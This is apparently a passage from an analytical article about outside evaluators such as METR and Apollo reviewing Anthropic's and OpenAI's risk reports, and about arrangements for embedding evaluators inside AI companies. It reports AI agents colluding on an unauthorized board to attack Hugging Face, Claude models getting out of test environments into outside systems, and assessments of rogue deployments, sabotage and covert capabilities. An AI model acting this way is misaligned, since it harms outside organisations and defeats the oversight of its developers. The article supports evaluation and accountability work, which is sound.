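Payment can also help an evaluator, because a contract can entitle it to a certain level of access by a certain date, while an unpaid evaluator may have to rely on goodwill. METR's experience suggests that refusing fees solves only part of the problem, since METR takes none and still held back to preserve its relationships. Apollo probably faces the same pressure over access, and its fees are a further concern.

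| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for assessments | Donors, with a small part of its income from a European contract | Generally the party that commissions the work | The British government |
| What it needs from companies | Access and, for now, free tokens | Access and fees | Access |
| Main protection | No company money, no gifts from frontier-company staff, disclosure of remaining conflicts | Pay that does not depend on results, and recusal of staff with a financial interest | Public funding |
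| Main weakness | A company can refuse to take part | The client can refuse to hire it again | Ministers also want AI companies to invest and cooperate |

Government institutes do not rely on fees or on donations from wealthy employees, but they have political reasons for caution. In February 2025, on the day it gave the AI Security Institute its present name, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A government that hopes to use a company's models may prefer to raise safety concerns privately. Karnofsky thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to publicly judge particular companies' risk practices. If so, they could not write the published reviews that Anthropic's policy calls for.

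METR's income from the UK institute and the European AI Office makes it less dependent on the companies, because both are public bodies that want to know about the dangers. This income could also make METR more careful about criticizing governments, though there is no sign of that so far.

Unlike METR, Apollo and the British institute, the European AI Office has the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from developers and obtain access to their models for evaluation, with fines for companies that refuse. An evaluator working for the office under those powers would not need to let a company withdraw quietly.

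## What happened when evaluators began reviewing companies' risk reports?

METR began judging Anthropic's arguments about risk in October 2025, two years after advising the company on its first safety policy. It considered whether the company's conclusions were right and, separately, whether the evidence supported them. In May 2026, for example, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

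### Practice runs

The first review concerned sabotage, the risk that a model acts on its own against its developers' intentions and so contributes to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but "not fully negligible" for the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. They described the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's policy might later impose. METR, which reviewed the report, had ties to one of its four authors, Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop and pitch responsible scaling policies in 2023.

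Anthropic published the report with an internal review, which Hubinger co-wrote, and an outside review by METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the internal review and drafts of the report with and without redactions, answered written questions, and let METR interview its staff. The two drafts let METR see exactly what would be withheld from the public. But METR still had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and it admitted that its procedures would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

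The second review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment, meaning how likely its tests were to detect a harmful tendency if the model had one. A clean result from an insensitive test is only weak evidence that a model isn't hiding such a tendency.

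Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR published two reviews, one of the version dated February 11 and one of a draft it received on March 3. METR said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later draft.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. The company had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* traces the argument, which went roughly like this:

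- Anthropic understands AI research better than any other field, so it can use a model's ability there as an early sign of what the model could do in other sciences.
- A model that cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic is not close to automating AI research.
- Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace such a researcher.
- The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

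Anthropic had few good tests for the claim about Opus 4.6, because the model did so well on most of the company's autonomy evaluations that they no longer showed its limits. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

The lowest estimate the 16 employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR considered this a significant flaw because the answers were compatible with any probability from 0 to 50 percent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic would have had a unanimous result in support of a "very low" risk.

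Five of the 16 employees had not chosen that answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify their answers, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. That could correct a mistaken "yes" but not a mistaken "no", so it could only make the model look weaker. METR saw summaries of the conversations, not the messages themselves, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

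The wording of the survey may have pushed answers in the same direction. Its title referred to ASL-4, and employees were told at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's findings don't contradict Karnofsky's belief that the pressure to stay below this threshold led to no unreasonable decisions, but they show how a preference for one answer could affect the evidence without anyone being dishonest.

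METR also doubted that employees could answer such a question accurately. In its randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, it had found that people judge these effects poorly. It was especially skeptical when employees who had not used a model much guessed what it could do with better tools.

The other problems were in the logic of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had asserted, without arguing for it, that AI research was a good early sign for other sciences, though METR thought this was probably true. METR also pointed out that a model could be dangerous without fully automating research. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

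### Why METR still agreed

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the Risk Report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. METR had measured Opus 4.6 on its own software tasks, and the model had been on sale for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also shared examples of the model's mistakes and some results of its internal monitoring for faster progress, which METR found useful but not sufficient by themselves.

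Months of uneventful public use are a reasonable basis for judging the risk from a released model, but they can't help a company decide whether to release one. Anthropic had no such record when it launched Opus 4.6, and there will never be one for a model that a company uses only internally. By the time METR published its review on May 8, Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the company's conclusion nor METR's agreement covered.

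METR recommended that future surveys include an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and better information about how long each person had used the model. Above all, it wanted evidence that did not depend on opinion, such as how fast Anthropic's algorithms were becoming more efficient and how much the company was spending on different inputs to research.

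### Two versions of the same review

METR gave Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. On April 27 it delivered two finished reviews: an original that assessed the Risk Report as it then stood, and an updated version that assessed the report as METR expected it to look after Anthropic's corrections.

Only two criticisms disappeared between the versions. The more serious one concerned Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five employees Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one had not answered. The lesser criticism was that the Risk Report had left "modest" out of its description of the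 improvements to the model's tools, which slightly overstated the results.

METR advised readers to use the original review, because it assessed the report as METR had received it. The updated review rates Anthropic's presentation of its evidence as having no problems, so someone who read only that version and skipped the appendix would not learn that the company had misreported its main piece of evidence until an outsider checked it. The expected corrections also left the larger criticisms in place, because rewording a sentence about the survey would not fix flaws in the survey itself. That would take a new survey or different evidence.

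A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to remove sensitive information from the review and a general right to veto its publication. METR accepted the veto right because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic used neither right. It had also agreed that METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed publication. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

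### When Anthropic must seek a review

Anthropic's policy probably did not require it to commission the May review. Section 3.6 of version 3.0 requires such a review only for heavily redacted reports on models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and the company maintained that Opus 4.6 was not such a model. For other reports, Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, as thezvi noted.

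Karnofsky attributed the late requirement to a shortage of impartial reviewers. But METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's reports voluntarily, and was working on a third within weeks of the new policy. The shortage was a reason for Anthropic to avoid a promise it might be unable to keep, but it did not prevent these reviews.

It is also unclear whether METR would meet Anthropic's standard of avoiding even the appearance of a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must now approve the reviewer, had not used its own power to request a review by the time of the August Risk Report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

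### Four companies and one incident

METR did not want to depend on companies' own accounts of their risks. In autumn 2025 it set out to produce what its *Progress Report* (2025) called the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessments of near-term risk from losing control of frontier AI. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which of their secrets the report could include, but they did not control METR's conclusions.

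The report focused mainly on "rogue deployments", in which a group of AI agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one between mid-February and mid-March 2026. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

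METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as a better method than assessing each model when it goes on sale, because METR can repeat it periodically and cover what a company uses internally. The method would also reduce the delay that limited the May review, though the report still appeared two months after the period it covered.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On July 28, METR published proposals for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, including what access they would need and how they should share findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* lists the main requests: to read the agents' transcripts, interview employees, and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior.

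On August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report, METR published its own inquiry into the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. By October, METR was also investigating incidents in which Claude models had got out of test environments and into outside organizations' systems.

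### The August 2026 Risk Report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report under very different conditions. The October review covered the risk of models misbehaving in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had based its case on several claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly and that existing safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from misbehavior it knew about. Anthropic had also asked Claude to review the assessment, but that could not replace an outside review because the assessment was about Claude models.

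Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments. That is reassuring about Anthropic's conduct, but less so about the strength of the review, which relied entirely on the internal version of the company's own report.

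The November review, which covered the section on automated research, drew on a much deeper investigation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

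METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet do the work on its own. Anthropic was therefore speeding up in the way METR had warned about in May, without full automation.

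METR was as wary of employees' opinions as it had been in the spring, even though this time they suggested more risk. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. This consistency makes its criticism of the February survey more credible, since a reviewer who wanted to alarm people would have emphasized the polls.

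METR also acknowledged weaknesses in its estimate. The benchmark index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw nothing that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the investigation.

### Access and redaction

Outsiders cannot examine much of the reasoning behind these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR conceded that readers have to trust its judgment more than they ideally should. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi singled out the redacted analysis of possible research bottlenecks as a loss.

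Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the very risk METR was worried about. The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. It also justifies the most secrecy where the risk is greatest, since the best evidence of rapid progress will usually reveal how to achieve it.

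Readers can infer little from the companies' formal rights about how much a review will reveal. Anthropic had a veto over the May and October reviews but removed nothing. In November, after METR had seen far more, Anthropic removed a great deal. Deeper access made METR's conclusions better informed but harder for others to verify.

METR and Anthropic still disagreed about timing. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had by July 15 had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its forecast, so it did not concede that the models it had by July 15 had already crossed it.

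The review may have sped up the declaration, but Anthropic was already working on the question. On the day METR published its review, McCandlish promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

### The pledge to let evaluators inside

By then both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised a more permanent arrangement. In his essay of September 12, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI,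 signed a White House accord that called for an independent external auditor or evaluator.

One argument for having evaluators work inside companies is that outside tests are limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much beyond the specific settings tested. An evaluator inside a company can watch how the models behave in real work.

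Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too small and too close to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR had. He thought accounting rules would probably force METR to recuse itself, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as conflicted.

His strongest point is about authority. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot expel its supervisor. But his essay appeared before Anthropic announced any terms, and those terms addressed some of the concern about what METR could publish.

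Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two had run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, and it would not easily meet the one Karnofsky described for reviewers.

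In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may describe what kind of material is missing and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

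Anthropic has arranged its outside evaluators in three tiers:

- At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.
- In the middle, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval.
- At the highest, evaluators have access close to an employee's. METR was the only one there in October.

These are better terms than METR had for any of its earlier reviews of Anthropic. But six people cannot watch everything, and the exception for model architecture could cover a lot if Anthropic interprets it broadly. McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from this arrangement, so its heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will apply the new rules.

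### OpenAI's version

OpenAI took longer, and a dispute over its employees' contact with evaluators came first. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told reporters they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. Either way, the firings may discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators, who depend on such conversations to learn what to look for.

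On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
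| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show that control over employees' statements can matter as much as control over documents. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI against rumors, but it also lets the company keep an employee's concerns out of the report by refusing to confirm them.

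METR will set its own priorities within the training run, with access to monitoring records and intermediate versions of the model. It also asked to study internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but the agreement does not include this. A second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

Thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. The agreements are short pilots, and OpenAI gives the evaluators no access to its Slack and limits whom they can talk to. The three fired researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had publicly committed to much more. Calvin, the policy advocate, called METR's part extremely narrow but considered the collaborations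 reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task Amodei had given embedded evaluators in September.
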